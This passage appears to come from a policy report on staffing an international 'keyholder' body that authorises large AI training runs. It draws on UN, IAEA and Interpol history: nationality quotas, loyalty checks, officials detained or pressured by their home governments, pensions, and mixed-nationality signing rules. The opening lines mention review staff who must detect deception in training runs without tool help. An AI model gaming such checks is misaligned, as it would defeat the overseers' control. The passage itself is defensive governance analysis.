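With three-day licences, 20 renewals take two months, by which time a three-month run would be two-thirds complete. The staff should therefore examine the largest clusters much more often. They would also need to spot the deception without the tool's help, so even a highly automated keyholder would need a core of people with recent experience of training large models.

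### Who gets the senior posts

The UN sets each member a target range for a large group of professional posts. The formula weights the member's financial contribution at 55%, membership itself at 40% and population at 5%. The IAEA compares each region's share of posts with its share of the regular budget. By that measure, the Far East was short by 52 people and North America by 31 in June 2025.

A keyholder could meet regional targets like these in full and still give the great powers most of its influential jobs. At the IAEA, China had 39 of the 1,136 regular professional staff and the United States had 98, but four of the six deputy directors general came from China, France, Russia and the United States.

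*Who Runs the International System?* (Novosad and Werker, 2019) examined the nationalities of the most senior officials in the UN secretariat over 60 years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries were the most over-represented for their size. Democracy, spending on diplomacy, and economic and military power all predicted a larger share of posts, even after controlling for differences in the supply of qualified people. This suggests that governments compete successfully for senior posts, but it cannot show what their nationals do in those posts.

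### Loyalty checks, loans and an arrest

In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on Americans who worked at the UN or wanted to. Trygve Lie had already dismissed several of those under investigation. Twenty-one staff appealed to the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which ruled for 11 of them that year. It ordered the UN to reinstate four, but Hammarskjöld declined and the tribunal awarded them compensation instead.

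The United States opposed paying, so the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice. In July 1954 the court said, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly had no right to refuse. Another tribunal ruled for UNESCO staff who had lost their jobs after refusing to cooperate with the American loyalty board, and the court upheld those rulings in 1956. Most of the staff still lost their jobs despite the rulings in their favor. American screening continued until a federal court ruled against it in 1986.

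The Soviet Union had more direct control, because it lent nearly all its nationals to the UN on fixed-term contracts and took part of their pay. Vladimir Yakimetz, who had worked at the UN since 1977, asked for asylum in the United States in February 1983 and resigned from his Soviet government post. The UN let his contract lapse that December, although his supervisor had recommended keeping him. The Administrative Tribunal rejected his appeal, and in 1987 the World Court declined to overturn the tribunal's decision. An official on loan who broke with his government could therefore expect to lose his UN job as well.

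China went further with Meng Hongwei, the president of Interpol, who disappeared after travelling from France to China in September 2018. On 7 October China announced that it was investigating him, and Interpol received his resignation the same day. A Chinese court later sentenced him to 13 and a half years in prison for bribery. Meng was also a Chinese vice-minister, and Interpol's secretary general ran its daily work, so there is no sign that China detained him to change an Interpol decision. But Interpol could not establish whether he had resigned freely. A keyholder should treat any resignation or signature from an officer in custody as invalid.

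### Does nationality change decisions?

Officials sometimes favour their own countries. *Towards the Greater Good?* (Gehring and Schneider, 2018) studied the European commissioners for agriculture, who control a large part of the EU's budget. A country's share of the whole budget rose by about one percentage point, or €850 million a year, while its national held the post. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) found that the court's judges tended to vote for their own countries and for countries of similar wealth.

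Neither study shows that governments gave instructions. The officials may have sincerely seen their own country's case as stronger, and rules against outside instructions can't prevent that. The results also come from politicians and judges, who have more room for interpretation than an inspector measuring uranium. A keyholder's reviewers would both measure and interpret, and their nationality would probably matter most when they judge questions of purpose and legitimacy.

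### Comparing the remedies

Single ten-year terms, already suggested for signers, would also reduce turnover among the experts. About ten out of 100 would leave each year instead of 14, but the experts' skills would become more outdated. The Vienna think tank suggests sabbaticals for IAEA inspectors, and a keyholder's experts could spend theirs at universities or public institutes instead of AI companies.

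Pensions need protection from home governments too. Under agreements that took effect in 1981, the UN's pension fund transferred the pension rights of departing Soviet staff to the Soviet social security system. Many were still trying to recover their losses long after the Soviet Union collapsed. A keyholder should pay pensions directly to former staff, in a country of their choice, and its treaty should forbid transferring pension rights to a government.

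The ban on industry jobs for departing signers could also cover expert reviewers. If 14 experts left each year and the keyholder paid each $200,000 a year for two years, it would support 28 people at any time, at a cost of $5.6 million a year. That is affordable, but two years away from frontier AI could do lasting damage to a researcher's career.

Mixed-nationality signing teams would protect better against pressure from a home government. Suppose that a government can always control its own nationals and that every other officer has the usual 10% chance of capture. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance of wrongful release is 5.2% if one of the government's nationals is on the team, the same as if the government held one share of the key itself. With two nationals, the government needs only one of the other three officers, and the chance rises to 27%. No two signers should therefore share a nationality,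 and the same rule should apply to substitutes. Nationality is an imperfect guide to an officer's ties, though, since someone from a neutral country may have spent a whole career in California.
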